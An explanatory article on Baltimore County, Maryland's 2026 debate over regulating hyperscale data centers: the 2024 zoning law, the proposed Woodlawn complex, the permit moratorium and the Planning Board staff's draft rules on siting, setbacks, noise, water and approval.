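# The September 2026 public hearing on data centers in Baltimore County, Maryland

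## What was the hearing about, and who decides on data centers in the county?

On the evening of Thursday, September 3, 2026, the Planning Board of Baltimore County, Maryland, held a public hearing on how the county should regulate data centers, which are buildings full of computers that store and process large amounts of data. The Planning Board is an appointed body that studies land use. About three dozen protesters gathered outside its office in Towson before the hearing, according to the local news site Baltimore Fishbowl, and an overflow crowd then told the board that it did not want large data centers in the county. CBS News' *Baltimore County residents speak out against data centers at public hearing* (2026) also reported that residents "packed" the hearing to oppose them.

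At the hearing, the board took comment on a 51-page draft report in which county staff proposed rules for data centers in general, such as where they could go and who would review them. No developer had an application before the board that night. A proposed 150-megawatt center in Woodlawn, on the county's west side, had set off the dispute, but the county could not have issued it a permit in September. In February the County Council had passed a moratorium that, The Banner reported, kept the county from issuing data center permits while the board studied the subject. The Woodlawn developer had not filed a permit request before that vote.

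The same board had met about data centers twice before. On May 21, before there was a draft report, it invited residents to speak. More than 50 did, many of them after a rally outside, WMAR-2 News reported. CBS News' *Baltimore County residents weigh in on potential data centers at public hearing* covers that May meeting, not the September hearing. On July 16, staff presented the draft report. About 50 people filled the small hearing room, according to The Banner (2026), but the board took no public comment. At the September hearing, which the February law required the board to hold, residents could respond to written proposals.

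### What a data center is, and why AI has made them larger

The Maryland Department of the Environment describes data centers as buildings filled with computers that store information and power the internet. Email, bank records and streamed films pass through them, but most people had no reason to notice the older ones.

AI changed the scale of data centers. Training or running a large AI system takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which companies do by putting thousands of specialized chips in one place. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so a building with more chips needs a bigger power supply and more cooling, and usually diesel generators in case the grid fails. *Ban New Construction of Hyperscale AI data centers in Baltimore County*, a petition by opponents in the county, also attributes larger buildings, heavier electricity use and new utility equipment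 to AI's demand for computing power. The petition is campaign material, but this claim is uncontroversial.

The draft report was about hyperscale data centers, according to WMAR-2 News' *Report on data centers in Baltimore County recommends strict regulations*. These are the largest data centers, of the kind built for cloud computing and AI.

Developers and officials usually give the size of a data center in megawatts, which measure how much electricity it draws at a given moment. One megawatt is one million watts. A 150-megawatt center running at full capacity for 24 hours would use 3,600 megawatt-hours. Neighboring Baltimore City passed its own moratorium in May 2026 that applies to data centers of 10 megawatts or more, Baltimore Fishbowl reported, and the Woodlawn proposal was fifteen times that size.

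### Who does what

Baltimore County has no incorporated towns or cities, so the county government writes the land-use rules for all of it, including communities such as Woodlawn and Towson.

The Planning Board only makes recommendations, so nothing it did in September could by itself allow or forbid a data center. In February, the council had told it to study the environmental and economic effects of data centers, hold a public hearing on its findings and send the council recommendations by October 1. The board's advice can have lasting effects, though. For example, the boundary that still separates the county's suburbs from its farmland dates to a Planning Board decision in 1967.

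The County Council makes the law. Under the charter of Baltimore County, the county's equivalent of a constitution, the council holds all of the county's law-making power, and that includes zoning. In September 2026 it had seven members, each elected for four years from a district of about 118,000 people. Baltimore County Council's *Legislative Branch* sets out how a bill moves:

1. A member introduces the bill. The council chair does so for bills that the county executive wants.
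2. The county publishes notice of it in a newspaper in two consecutive weeks, and the council discusses it at a work session before the vote.
3. The bill needs four votes out of seven. If the council has not passed it within 65 days of its introduction, it fails automatically.
4. The council sends a passed bill to the county executive within two days. The executive, who is the elected head of the county government, then has 10 days to sign it, return it unsigned or veto it. An unsigned bill still becomes law.
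5. Five council members can override a veto.

A bare majority of four council members can pass data center rules, but overriding a veto by the county executive takes five votes. New laws normally take effect 45 days after enactment, and a bill needs at least five votes to set a different date.

These numbers were about to change because the county was going to elect a larger council in November 2026. Under the charter, new members take office on the first Monday in December. People who spoke to the Planning Board in September were therefore indirectly addressing both councils, since the sitting council would receive the board's recommendations but the new one might well be the one to act on them.

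An administrative law judge, who is a county hearing officer, can decide on a project at a particular site after holding a public hearing on it. In the draft report, staff proposed using this process for data centers in "overburdened and underserved communities."

State agencies also regulate data centers. The Maryland Department of the Environment says local zoning is generally the first step, because the county determines where a data center may go. The department then handles pollution permits, including those for backup generators, each of which requires a local meeting and a comment period. A data center that draws its own cooling water, rather than buying it from a local utility, needs a state permit that limits withdrawals. The Public Service Commission, a separate state agency, oversees the power companies and reviews how very large new customers affect the grid. A county council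 can therefore keep a data center out through zoning, but it does not control everything about a data center it allows.

### The terms of the argument

Zoning rules determine what an owner may do with each parcel of land and how densely they may build on it. Much of the dispute in Baltimore County is about which zones should allow data centers and what approval process a developer should have to go through in those zones.

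Under by-right approval, a data center project that meets the written rules is approved without any official considering whether it belongs on that site. This makes approval easy for developers, but neighbors may have no chance to object or even find out about a project. Loudoun County in northern Virginia took this approach and attracted about 200 data centers, according to The BayNet (2026), before it began requiring stricter reviews. Prince George's County, Maryland, followed a similar strategy, and a $5 billion data center project on a former mall site there was approved in 2024 before most nearby residents knew about it.

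Under case-by-case review in Baltimore County, an administrative law judge considers whether the project belongs at the proposed site. Elsewhere in Maryland, this kind of review is called a "special exception" or "conditional use". A developer can meet every written standard and still be denied, so residents tend to prefer this process and builders tend not to.

A moratorium stops applications and permits for a limited time. The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group that favors moratoriums, says in *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* that their usual purpose is to give a local government time to rewrite its code. It recommends a pause of at least 180 days and notes that a pause can end in a ban, as it did in Groton, Connecticut. In Maryland, by the summer of 2026, Montgomery County had approved a six-month pause and Harford County had adopted the state's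 first outright ban. Baltimore County's measure was a pause that ran to January 1, 2027 at the latest.

The Urban-Rural Demarcation Line, which is unique to Baltimore County, separates land meant for public water, sewer and development from land the county keeps rural. The Planning Board approved it in 1967 to spend infrastructure money efficiently in urban areas and preserve natural and agricultural resources elsewhere, according to the county. The line has concentrated residents on the suburban third of the county's land, where about 765,000 people live, compared with about 85,000 on the rural two-thirds, according to figures in The Banner. The rural zoning also helps protect drinking water for both the county and Baltimore City.

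Staff proposed keeping data centers inside the county's urban-rural line, so its exact position could decide whether a parcel is open to one. For years, the map of the line was so coarse that telling whether a property was urban or rural took a good deal of interpretation, according to Baltimore County's *URDL*, a description of the county's mapping data. The county has since drawn a new version.

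### Timeline

At the time of the hearing, the Planning Board was working toward recommended rules for data centers. Meanwhile, the council was deciding how long to keep the moratorium in place. Before a Planning Board meeting on the data center study, WMAR-2 News reported that some council members wanted to extend the moratorium to December 2027.

The council voted for a longer pause on Tuesday, September 22 (Bansil, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*, 2026), though an advance notice had given the day as Monday (CBS News, *Baltimore County to vote on extending data center moratorium until December 2027*, 2026). The vote did not adopt the draft report's rules.

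The table takes the moratorium's start date from *Maryland Moratoria*, an online tracker of local pauses. The tracker also lists the measure as retroactive to January 5, the day the bill was introduced.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The County Council passes a zoning law that opens parts of the county to data centers | The Banner |
| Winter 2025–26 | A developer's plan for a 150-megawatt data center in Woodlawn causes a public uproar | The Banner |
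| February 2, 2026 | The council enacts a moratorium and orders a Planning Board study | *Maryland Moratoria* |
| May 21, 2026 | The Planning Board holds a public input meeting in Towson | WMAR-2 News |
| July 16, 2026 | County staff present the draft report to the board | The Banner |
| September 3, 2026 | The board holds its public hearing on the draft report | Baltimore Fishbowl |
| September 17, 2026 | Scheduled date for the board's vote on the report | The Banner |
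| September 22, 2026 | The council extends the moratorium by one year | Bansil |
| October 1, 2026 | Deadline for the board's recommendations to reach the council | The Banner |
| December 7, 2026 | First Monday in December, the charter's date for the new council to take office | Baltimore County |

### Baltimore City is a separate government

Baltimore City is not part of Baltimore County. The city has its own mayor, City Council and Planning Commission, and none of them has a say over land in Woodlawn or Towson, which are in the county. The two governments are easy to confuse because their names are similar and because, in 2026, both were arguing about data centers in the same weeks, often in front of full rooms.

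The city's moratorium, passed in May, was to last one year and came with a nine-month study. City Councilmember Phylicia Porter also sponsored Bill 26-0174, which drew a packed crowd to a meeting of the city's Planning Commission. The bill would require each data center to go through a conditional use process with a health equity assessment, public input and a City Council vote, according to WMAR-2 News' *Debate over data centers returns to Baltimore City as neighbors oppose legislation*. The City Council was weighing new regulations on September 25, according to Opilo (2026) in *What we learned this week about Baltimore’s plans for data centers*. The county had extended its own pause three days earlier.

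The two proposals also differ in who would decide on projects. Under the city bill, elected politicians would vote on each one. Under the county's draft, the council would write the rules, and an administrative law judge would decide any project that needed individual review.

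## How did data centers come to be allowed, and what was proposed in Woodlawn?

On August 5, 2024, the County Council voted six to one to pass Bill 54-24, which allowed data centers in parts of Baltimore County. The bill grew out of negotiations over a park.

### Bill 54-24

In the summer of 2024, Baltimore County was partway through a two-year effort to buy the site of a former power plant in Middle River, on the county's east side, and turn it into a public park. As part of the deal, the landowners would keep about 30 acres for a battery storage facility, The Banner reported. That required a zoning change, which Councilman David Marks, a Republican from Perry Hall, proposed. His bill also covered data centers, which some people considered good for economic development.

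The county auditor's summary of the bill, in Baltimore County Council's *Notes to the Agenda* (2024), shows that the rules for batteries closely matched the park deal. A storage facility needed at least 30 acres, about what the landowners were keeping, and a transmission line within half a mile, which a former power plant is likely to have. Neither condition applied to data centers, so a bill drafted around one site opened many more places to data centers than to batteries.

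| Rule in the bill as introduced | Data centers | Battery storage |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the listed zones | By right | By right |
| Minimum site | None listed | 30 acres |
| Distance from a transmission line | None listed | Half a mile at most |
| Setback from lot and street lines | 10 feet | 10 feet |
| Height of main structure | Up to 60 feet | Up to 60 feet |

The bill defined a data center as one or more buildings housing computers, storage equipment and supporting infrastructure that an organization uses to handle large amounts of data. The definition had no size limit, so a company's own server building and a 150-megawatt complex counted as the same use, and both qualified for by-right approval in five zones. Four were manufacturing zones, ranging from "restricted" to "heavy." The fifth, R.C. 5, is one of the Resource Conservation zones that the county applies to rural land.

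The bill's building rules were lenient. A 60-foot building could stand 10 feet from a neighbor's lot line, and the bill required no space between data centers. The developer had to provide one parking space for each employee on the largest shift and a landscaped buffer around the buildings. The auditor listed no limit on electricity or water use. The bill's rules took precedence over any other zoning regulations they conflicted with.

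The auditor's summary also has no limit on where in the county data centers could go. Before passing the bill, the council amended it to allow them only east of Pulaski Highway (U.S. Route 40) or south of Liberty Road. This confined them to the county's southeast and southwest corners, and residents later objected that it put them in poorer and minority communities. The law also includes noise restrictions, according to The BayNet. The auditor's summary has none, so the council may have added those by amendment too.

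### What council members said they had understood

By early 2026, several council members were saying they had not understood what the 2024 bill would allow. Councilman Pat Young, a Democrat from Catonsville who voted for it, told The BayNet, "I was thinking, like, a 1990s data center. How big could it be?" At a January 2026 council debate, Young said members had not pictured the effects on infrastructure, water and power.

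The two data centers already in the county, in Nottingham and Owings Mills, would not have corrected that impression, because both were small facilities of the kind that serve a single organization. But the bill's definition did not exclude larger ones, and a council member who expected only small data centers could have asked for a size limit.

Councilman Julian Jones, a Democrat from Woodstock, gave a different reason for voting yes. The council has a long-standing custom of deferring to the member whose district a zoning bill affects, and Jones told The Banner that it had influenced the vote. The custom makes more sense for a change to one property than for this bill, which the auditor had marked as affecting all council districts.

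Marks, the sponsor, said that the bill was meant to preserve the Middle River land as open space and that "No one was thinking about data centers." This is hard to reconcile with the bill, which was titled "Data Centers and Energy Storage Devices" and which defined data centers and set building rules for them. Marks may have meant that nobody had a particular data center in mind. By January 2026, Marks considered the data center provisions unnecessary.

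Councilman Izzy Patoka, a Democrat from Pikesville, cast the only vote against the bill. He was forgiving about it afterward, saying that people often expect council members to be experts when they are not, and that the council often has to go back and fix its laws.

All of these explanations came after data centers had become unpopular, when Young, Jones and Patoka were running for county executive. The three had good reason to distance themselves from the 2024 law or to present themselves as the ones who would fix it. Still, the claim that the council was not thinking about very large data centers is plausible, because the bill regulated parking and signs, which matter for any commercial building, but did not address electricity or water, the main concerns with a hyperscale data center.

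### The Woodlawn proposal

County residents learned in late 2025 that a developer wanted to build a data center of that kind. Security Land & Development Co. planned to replace a vacant Social Security Administration building in Woodlawn with a 150-megawatt complex on 42 acres. It would also donate five acres to Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE), the utility that delivers power in the county, for a new substation. A substation lowers the voltage of electricity from transmission lines for use nearby.

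The plan included buying a local motel, a Rodeway Inn, according to *New data center could be coming to Woodlawn area in Baltimore County*, an early report by the local radio station WCBM. State Senator Charles Sydnor III said construction could begin as early as June or July 2026.

The Social Security Administration ran a data center in Woodlawn from 1980 until about 2010. It used 5 megawatts, according to *Woodlawn Data Center, Baltimore, MD*, a history of the site by Nature Forward, a conservation group that opposes the project. The proposed data center would use 30 times as much. The agency later converted its data center to offices, many of which emptied when staff began working from home during the Covid-19 pandemic. The agency ended its lease with Security Land & Development in November 2023, nine months before the council passed Bill 54-24.

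Woodlawn is south of Liberty Road, on the side of the boundary where the 2024 law allowed data centers. In the five listed zones, a 150-megawatt project could get by-right approval just as a small one could.

#### The developer

Security Land & Development is a limited partnership that has owned the site for years. According to the 2003 deed that Nature Forward cites, its partners include the company Regency Affiliates and a family trust of the real estate developer Conrad Cafritz. Nature Forward found no history of data center development among the partners and reports that the partnership's state registration expired in 2023.

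The group suggests that the owners may intend to obtain permits and then sell the land, ready to build on, to a data center company. Landowners often do this, a practice called land entitlement, and Nature Forward says the owner of the Landover Mall site in Prince George's County did it with another property in Virginia. The suggestion that the Woodlawn owners plan to do the same is a guess. The developer's lawyer, Christopher Mudd, told the council in late January 2026 that his client was close to an agreement with a data center operator that would back the project. That agreement could be a sale, a lease or a partnership.

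#### The December 2025 meeting

Sydnor and two state delegates, Sheila Ruth and Aletheia McCaskill, told the community about the plan and held a public meeting on December 2, 2025, at Woodlawn High School. The Banner reported that about 100 residents came to oppose the project, some in shirts that read "NO DATA CENTERS." They raised concerns about water, electricity, noise and air pollution, and doubted the promises of jobs and tax revenue. Others objected to the 2024 law itself and to where it steered data centers.

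The panel included an electricians' union, IBEW Local 24, and the Office of People's Counsel, the state agency that represents utility customers. Most of the other panelists came from environmental groups, including Nature Forward, which said residents did not get clear answers about water use, home values or utility bills. With no operator, there may have been no answers to give, since water use, for example, depends largely on the cooling system the operator chooses.

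#### Permits and later status

Reports about permits at the site seem to conflict. The Banner reported that nobody had filed a permit request for the Woodlawn site before the council's vote on February 2, 2026. But Nature Forward counted 16 permits at the address, for plumbing and similar work, and says the owner applied in December 2023 to demolish the building and received permission in March 2024. A county spokesperson gave WCBM different dates for a demolition application (April and June, apparently of 2025) and said the developer had submitted no development plans.

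The most likely explanation is that the owner had sought permits to work on or tear down the old building, but none to build a data center. Permission to demolish an office building does not determine what may replace it.

The project did not start in the summer of 2026 because the county could not issue it a permit. As of May 2026, the developer had still not shared clear plans with the public, according to Nature Forward. In September, the council extended the freeze on permits by one year, Bansil reported, so the county still could not approve the proposal that autumn.

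### Bill 3-26, the pause and the study

Young introduced Bill 3-26 on January 5, 2026, about a month after the Woodlawn meeting. Other Maryland governments had already taken similar steps. Frederick and Prince George's counties had each paused data center permits, and state lawmakers had overridden Governor Wes Moore's veto of a statewide study. Young described the bill as a way to base decisions on research and on what had happened elsewhere, and said it was not about "shutting down construction in perpetuity."

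The bill's title, "Zoning Regulations – Data Center Study," mentions only the study, but the bill also stopped permits. Its main provisions were:

1. **Permits.** The county could not issue permits for data centers during the pause. The bill did not change the zones or building rules in the 2024 law.
2. **Retroactive date.** The pause reached back to January 5. A retroactive date prevents developers from rushing in applications while a council debates. In Woodlawn it made no difference, because the developer had not applied.
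3. **Study.** The Planning Board had to review how the rest of Maryland permits data centers, how much electricity and water they use on average, and how the county could offset the added demand.
4. **Recommendations.** The board had to advise the council on a definition of data centers, where they could go and what permits they should need. It also had to consider public hearings, notice to neighbors, whether applicants should describe their cooling technology, and whether data centers should be eligible for county money or tax credits.
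5. **Hearing and deadline.** The board had to hold a public hearing on its findings and report to the council by October 1, 2026.
6. **End of the pause.** The pause would end 90 days after the council received the study, or on January 1, 2027, if that came first.

The fourth item covers several things missing from the 2024 law. That law had defined data centers without regard to size and allowed them by right, so the council was asking the board to reconsider basic choices it had made 18 months earlier.

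#### When the pause would end

Young's original bill would have stopped permits until January 1, 2027. The council added the 90-day rule before passing the bill. If the board delivered its study on the October 1 deadline, the 90 days would run out on December 30, only two days before the original end date. If the board had finished early, for example on July 1, the pause would have ended on September 29.

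Neither end date left much time to write new rules. Bills usually take effect 45 days after they are enacted, so the council would have had to enact one by November 15 for it to be in force on December 30. The council held final votes on November 2 and November 16, according to its calendar, and the second date was one day too late. The bills due for a vote on November 2 included those introduced on October 5, four days after the study was due.

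The council could have skipped that wait with five votes. If the council had not extended the pause in September, the members taking office on December 7 would have had only about three weeks before the pause ended.

#### The votes

Mudd, the Maryland Tech Council, trade organizations and labor unions asked for a shorter pause, warning that a long one could drive away projects that would bring jobs and tax revenue. Mudd also urged the Baltimore County Council to look at what other counties had already learned. Frederick County had published a study of data centers' economic effects in 2023, and a Prince George's County task force had issued its recommendations in November 2025.

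Patoka offered an amendment to end the pause on August 30, saying the county needed to move quickly to bring in economic stimulus. It failed 5 to 2. August 30 was a month before the study was due, so unless the board finished early, the county would have had to start issuing permits again before the council had any recommendations. Patoka proposed the earlier end date despite having been the only member to vote against allowing data centers in 2024.

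The council then passed the bill unanimously on February 2, with all six of Young's colleagues as co-sponsors, The Banner reported. The bill needed five votes, probably because it took effect early.

### The repeal bill that the council never passed

The moratorium left the 2024 law in place. In January 2026, Marks and Patoka introduced a second bill to repeal the part that allowed data centers, and the council scheduled a final vote for February 17. That month, The BayNet wrote that the council had responded to the Woodlawn plan with the moratorium and "a separate measure repealing the 2024 regulations." A reader could easily take this to mean the repeal had passed.

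Baltimore County Council's *Pending Legislation* lists the repeal bill, Bill 9-26, "Data Centers and Energy Storage Devices – Partial Repeal and Clarification," as withdrawn. The repeal was "partial" because Bill 54-24 also covered battery storage, which the Middle River deal had required. Marks had said that the new bill would strike only the reference to data centers.

Repealing the 2024 law would have left county zoning without specific rules on where data centers could go, according to The Banner, but it would not have banned them. If a developer had then applied to build one, county officials would have had to decide whether the rest of the zoning code allowed it, perhaps by treating it as another kind of building, such as a warehouse. The 2024 law remained in force, so the rules were explicit, though very permissive.

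The council did not replace those rules in the months that followed. Baltimore County Council's list of 2026 bills includes only two adopted bills with data centers in their titles, Bill 3-26 and the extension of the pause, Bill 79-26. No bill that members introduced on October 5 or October 19 had data centers in its title.

In September 2026, the county's August 2024 zoning rules for data centers were still in place. They allowed data centers of any size by right in five zones, east of Pulaski Highway or south of Liberty Road. Only the temporary pause kept the county from issuing permits under those rules. If the pause ended before the council replaced them, the Woodlawn developer could apply under the August 2024 rules.

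## What rules did the draft report propose?

In the draft report, county staff recommended reversing most of what the 2024 law allowed, but they did not recommend a ban. Data centers would no longer be approved by right, could not be built on rural land, and would have to be at least 750 feet from homes.

### How staff prepared the draft

A working group from several county departments prepared the draft. The Banner called the group a task force. The petition for a ban attributes the report to the Planning Board, but in July the recommendations were only staff advice, which the board had not endorsed.

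The group had less than six months between the council's vote on February 2 and the presentation on July 16. Its study covered environmental, economic, public health and public utility impacts, according to a fiscal analysis that lists other counties' pauses (Howard County, 2026).

Guest presenters supplied some of the material, according to *Baltimore County's Interdepartmental Meetings on Data Centers*, a newsletter interview by thejoyofptap with one of the presenters, Faith Klareich. Klareich is a clean energy specialist who had served on Frederick County's data center work group and written two dissents to its final report. She showed the group a graphic of an 80-megawatt data center, a little over half the size of the Woodlawn proposal. It had cooling equipment across the roof, large fuel tanks and diesel generators the size of train cars.

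Mike Turner, vice chair of the Board of Supervisors in Loudoun County, Virginia, also presented. He said Loudoun should never have allowed data centers by right. Its zoning administrator had decided to treat them like office buildings, so developers could put them wherever the county allowed office parks, without public notice or a vote by the supervisors. Much of the written material the Baltimore County group received also came from Loudoun.

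Loudoun's experience is good evidence of what by-right approval can lead to, but it is less helpful for deciding where data centers should go in Baltimore County, which has only two small ones. Klareich told the newsletter that a county can copy another's policy but has to fit it to local conditions. She recommended a "visioning exercise," in which a county works out what each area will need, such as a hospital, before setting data center policy.

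WMAR-2 News' *We should have a say* reported that residents who spoke at the Planning Board's May 21 meeting urged the board to put specific requirements in any new rules. Rally participants outside called for more community involvement in data center projects, according to *Communities First, Not Big Tech*, a statement from CCAN Action Fund, an environmental group that took part. Several of the draft's recommendations match those requests, although staff may have already planned them.

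The table compares the draft with the 2024 law. Most of the entries for 2024 come from the county auditor's summary of the bill.

| Subject | 2024 law | Draft report |
|---|---|---|
| Zones | Four manufacturing zones and one rural zone | Mainly industrial areas |
| Rural land | Allowed in the one rural zone | None on farmland or beyond the Urban-Rural Demarcation Line |
| Distance | 10 feet from lot and street lines | 750 feet from homes; not near schools, parks or day cares |
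| Approval | By right | No by-right approval; case-by-case review in overburdened and underserved communities |
| Public meeting | No special requirement listed | An additional meeting before the concept plan |
| Power and water | No requirement listed | Proof of utility capacity; minimal water use |
| Noise | Some restrictions, according to The BayNet | 55 decibels |
| County incentives | Not addressed | None |
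| Agreements with the county | None listed | Required on environmental impacts; county to explore requiring them for community priorities |

### Where data centers could go

The draft report recommended limiting data centers "primarily" to industrial areas, according to the Banner, which leaves room for exceptions. Four of the five zones in the 2024 law are already manufacturing zones, so the main effect would be to remove the fifth, R.C. 5, which covers rural land. The council would have to list the zones to turn the recommendation into law.

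Two other recommendations would protect rural land more directly. One would prohibit data centers beyond the Urban-Rural Demarcation Line, which would rule out about two-thirds of the county. The other would prohibit them on agricultural land. Most of the county's farmland is beyond the line, so the farmland rule would mainly affect any farms on the suburban side.

On the suburban side, the 750-foot rule would probably exclude the most land. A single house would rule out a circle of about 40 acres, nearly the size of the whole Woodlawn site. At 400 feet, the circle would be less than 12 acres.

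Data centers in Prince George's County had to be at least 300 feet from homes, and a task force there recommended 400 feet in most cases, according to WTOP's *Report offers 14 recommendations to guide new data centers in Prince George's* (2025). Klareich told the newsletter that places such as schools, day cares and hospitals need a minimum of 1,500 to 2,000 feet for the sound to fade to a reasonable level. The Baltimore County draft's 750 feet is almost double the task force's 400 feet and half of Klareich's lower figure.

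Together, these rules could leave very little land for data centers. The line would exclude the rural part of the county, and the 750-foot rule would exclude most places near homes in the suburban part, where most residents live. The remaining land would mostly be the interiors of large industrial areas. Only a map of the county's homes and industrial parcels could show how many sites remain and whether any have enough power.

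The effect also depends on how the county measures the distance. If it measured from a home to the data center's walls, a developer with a large site could put the buildings at the far end and use the rest for parking or landscaping. If it measured to the edge of the property, one house 700 feet away would disqualify the whole site. The county would also have to decide whether generators and cooling equipment count as part of the building, since they make much of the noise.

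WMAR-2 News reported that staff also recommended keeping data centers away from schools, parks and day cares, but did not give a distance. If the distance were also 750 feet, a large park could exclude far more land than a house, because the buffer would run along the park's whole edge.

The 2024 law also has two location rules that neither The Banner nor WMAR-2 News mentioned in their reports on the draft. One is the boundary along Pulaski Highway and Liberty Road. If the council kept that boundary, new data centers would still go to the parts of the county where residents had said the law unfairly steered them.

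The other concerns the Chesapeake Bay Critical Area, a strip of land along tidal water where Maryland restricts development. The 2024 bill expressly allowed data centers there, according to the Baltimore County Council auditor's summary. Some shoreline land is industrial, so a rule that protected only farmland and homes might still allow data centers there.

### Who would approve a project

Staff recommended ending by-right approval and having an administrative law judge review each project in overburdened and underserved communities. The Banner's account does not specify who would decide on projects elsewhere. The council would need to choose a process for those projects, which could also be review by a judge.

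The definition of those communities would therefore matter greatly. Maryland's environmental law defines an underserved community as a census tract where at least 25% of residents have low incomes, at least 50% are nonwhite, or at least 15% have limited English. An overburdened community is a tract that ranks high on several measures of pollution and health risk. If the county used these definitions, a developer could check a site's status before buying it.

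County judges already hold hearings on ordinary development plans, including plans for uses that the zoning allows. An opinion published by Maryland Courts describes a developer's plan to build 16 houses on 6.8 acres in the Back River Neck area. The zoning allowed up to 23 houses, but the judge still held a two-day hearing at which county agencies and opponents gave their views.

A judge reviewing a plan like that mainly considers whether it meets the county's rules. Under case-by-case review, neighbors could argue against a data center itself as well as its layout or drainage.

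The judge's decision might not be final. A dispute over a proposed residential development in the county went before an administrative law judge and the county's Board of Appeals before it reached a state appellate court (Kehoe, 2025). Opponents of a data center could use the same route, and so could a developer whose project the judge rejected. Even an approved project could face a long delay.

Staff also recommended an additional public meeting before a developer submits a concept plan, the outline that comes before the detailed development plan. At that stage, a developer can still move buildings or choose another site without redoing much work.

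However, a developer may not know much about its project at an early meeting. The Woodlawn project, for example, had no operator when residents asked about it in December 2025. An early meeting would be more useful if the county also required the developer to provide specific information, such as the type of cooling system or the number of generators.

### Rules for power, water and noise

The draft would require developers to show that utilities have enough capacity. Baltimore County has no formal role in regulating energy, as *Ban New Construction of Hyperscale AI data centers in Baltimore County* notes, so it cannot order BGE to build a power line or decide what customers pay for one. But it can refuse to approve a building until the developer shows that the utilities can serve it. Turner had warned that Loudoun's power grid would not meet future demand even with its planned expansions.

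The county already has a similar rule for schools. Under a measure the council considered alongside the data center bill in 2024, the county generally could not approve new housing in a school district it projected would be overcrowded in three years. There was an exception if the county had already funded a new school or addition that would solve the problem.

A utility rule would also need to specify whether planned equipment counts. The requirement would be fairly easy to meet if a developer could count a substation that BGE had only planned, but few sites could take a very large data center if the equipment had to exist already. The council would also have to decide whether "adequate" means enough for the data center alone or for its neighbors too.

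Staff recommended that developers minimize water use. Neither news account mentions a numerical limit, and without one, a judge would have to decide whether a developer had done enough, which would depend on the cooling system. Klareich said that closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same fluid through sealed pipes, needs 75% to 90% less added water or fluid but can raise a data center's energy use by 10% to 15%. A developer who used it to meet the water rule could therefore find it harder to show that there was enough power.

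Staff recommended a noise limit of 55 decibels and noted that backup generators at hyperscale centers can reach 105 decibels. Every 10-decibel increase means ten times as much sound intensity, so the 50-decibel difference is a factor of 100,000. Distance would provide part of the reduction needed to meet the limit, and developers would have to achieve the rest with mufflers, enclosures or walls.

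The 55-decibel limit would be stricter, and data centers would be much quieter for neighbors, if the county measured the noise at the data center's property line rather than at a house 750 feet away. The council would also have to decide whether the limit covers generators during power failures and routine tests, or only the constant sound of the cooling equipment.

Klareich also said that a limit on one building does not control the total noise people hear. If traffic already produces 55 decibels at a house and a data center adds another 55, the total is about 58. Several data centers near each other could each comply while the neighborhood kept getting louder. To prevent that, the county would need to measure existing noise before construction and limit the total.

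### Incentives and agreements

The draft would make data centers ineligible for county financial incentives. In Bill 3-26, the council had asked the Planning Board to consider this. The rule would prevent the county from giving up some of the tax revenue that supporters cite as a main benefit of data centers. It would not affect any state incentives.

Staff recommended two kinds of agreements with developers. The Banner reported that developers would have to sign an agreement with the county on how they would mitigate their environmental impacts. According to WMAR-2 News, staff also recommended that the county "explore" requiring contracts that could contribute to community priorities, such as climate resilience funds and workforce development. The second recommendation is weaker, since the county could follow it by studying such contracts and then deciding not to require them.

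The caution may have had a legal reason. Klareich said that Maryland case law ties community benefits to zoning and land use, so county governments cannot really discuss benefits until a project has its zoning, site and permits. By then, a developer has much less reason to offer anything. Klareich's solution was to hold some of the discussion earlier, in a partnership that included residents and dealt with resources such as energy instead of land use.

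Klareich also recommended requiring developers to put money in escrow in case a data center closes. She worried that companies might abandon very large buildings that no other industry wanted, leaving the county to deal with them. Published accounts of the draft do not list an escrow requirement, though the county could include one in its agreements with developers.

### How the rules would apply in Woodlawn

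Suppose that the council had adopted the draft's recommendations as law and ended the moratorium, and that Security Land & Development then applied to build its 150-megawatt data center on the 42-acre Woodlawn site. The project would go through roughly these steps:

1. The county checks whether the site is on farmland or beyond the Urban-Rural Demarcation Line. Woodlawn is a built-up suburb and the site held an office building, so it would almost certainly pass.
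2. The county checks the zoning. The site would need to be in one of the industrial zones that the council chose, or qualify for an exception. The zoning map would settle this, and the site's past use as offices would not.
3. A surveyor measures the distance to the nearest homes, schools, parks and day cares. This could end the project. It cannot be settled without site measurements and a rule about where to measure from.
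4. The developer holds the additional public meeting. State legislators organized the one in December 2025, so it might not count.
5. The developer submits a concept plan and then more detailed plans. These would have to show how the data center would minimize water use and stay within 55 decibels. An engineer would need to know the equipment and measure the existing noise to check the second claim.
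6. The developer shows that there is enough utility capacity. BGE would have to confirm that it could deliver 150 megawatts. The plan to donate five acres for a substation suggests that the existing equipment is not enough, so the result could depend on whether planned equipment counts.
7. An administrative law judge holds a hearing, if Woodlawn qualifies as an overburdened or underserved community. Most Woodlawn residents are Black, so it would probably qualify under the state's definition. The judge could reject the project even if it had passed every earlier step.
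8. The developer signs an agreement with the county on environmental impacts, and possibly another on community benefits. The developer could not receive county incentives.

The result of the third step depends heavily on the measurements. If the 42 acres formed a square, each side would be about 1,350 feet long. A 750-foot buffer from homes right along one side would leave a strip about 600 feet deep, or roughly 19 acres. If there were also homes along the opposite side, the two buffers would overlap and leave nowhere to build. These figures are only a guide, because the real site is not a perfect square and its neighbors are not all at the property line.

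The developer might still be able to build a smaller project. According to the petition, a hyperscale data center covers eight acres on average, so a 19-acre strip could hold one. But the proposed 150-megawatt complex was planned to cover all 42 acres, so the developer would have to fit it into less than half that area or reduce its capacity.

Under the 2024 law, by contrast, a judge might still hold a hearing on the development plan but could not reject the project solely because a data center was unsuitable for Woodlawn.

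### Why the draft did not include a ban

The Planning Board could have recommended a ban, which *Maryland Moratoria* lists among the possible outcomes of the Bill 3-26 study. Harford County adopted one in the weeks before the July presentation. Neither The Banner nor WMAR-2 News reported whether staff had seriously considered a ban or why they chose regulation.

The council's instructions may partly explain this, since Bill 3-26 asked mostly about how to regulate data centers. The working group's presenters also came from counties that already had or expected data centers, and much of their advice was about managing the effects.

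A ban would also have required a narrower definition of data centers. The 2024 law's definition has no size limit, so banning everything it covers could prevent a hospital or bank from putting up a small server building. Opponents avoid this problem in their petition by seeking a ban only on new hyperscale AI data centers. The draft's restrictions have the same problem, because a 750-foot buffer that makes sense for a 150-megawatt complex would be excessive for a small company's servers.

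### Early reactions

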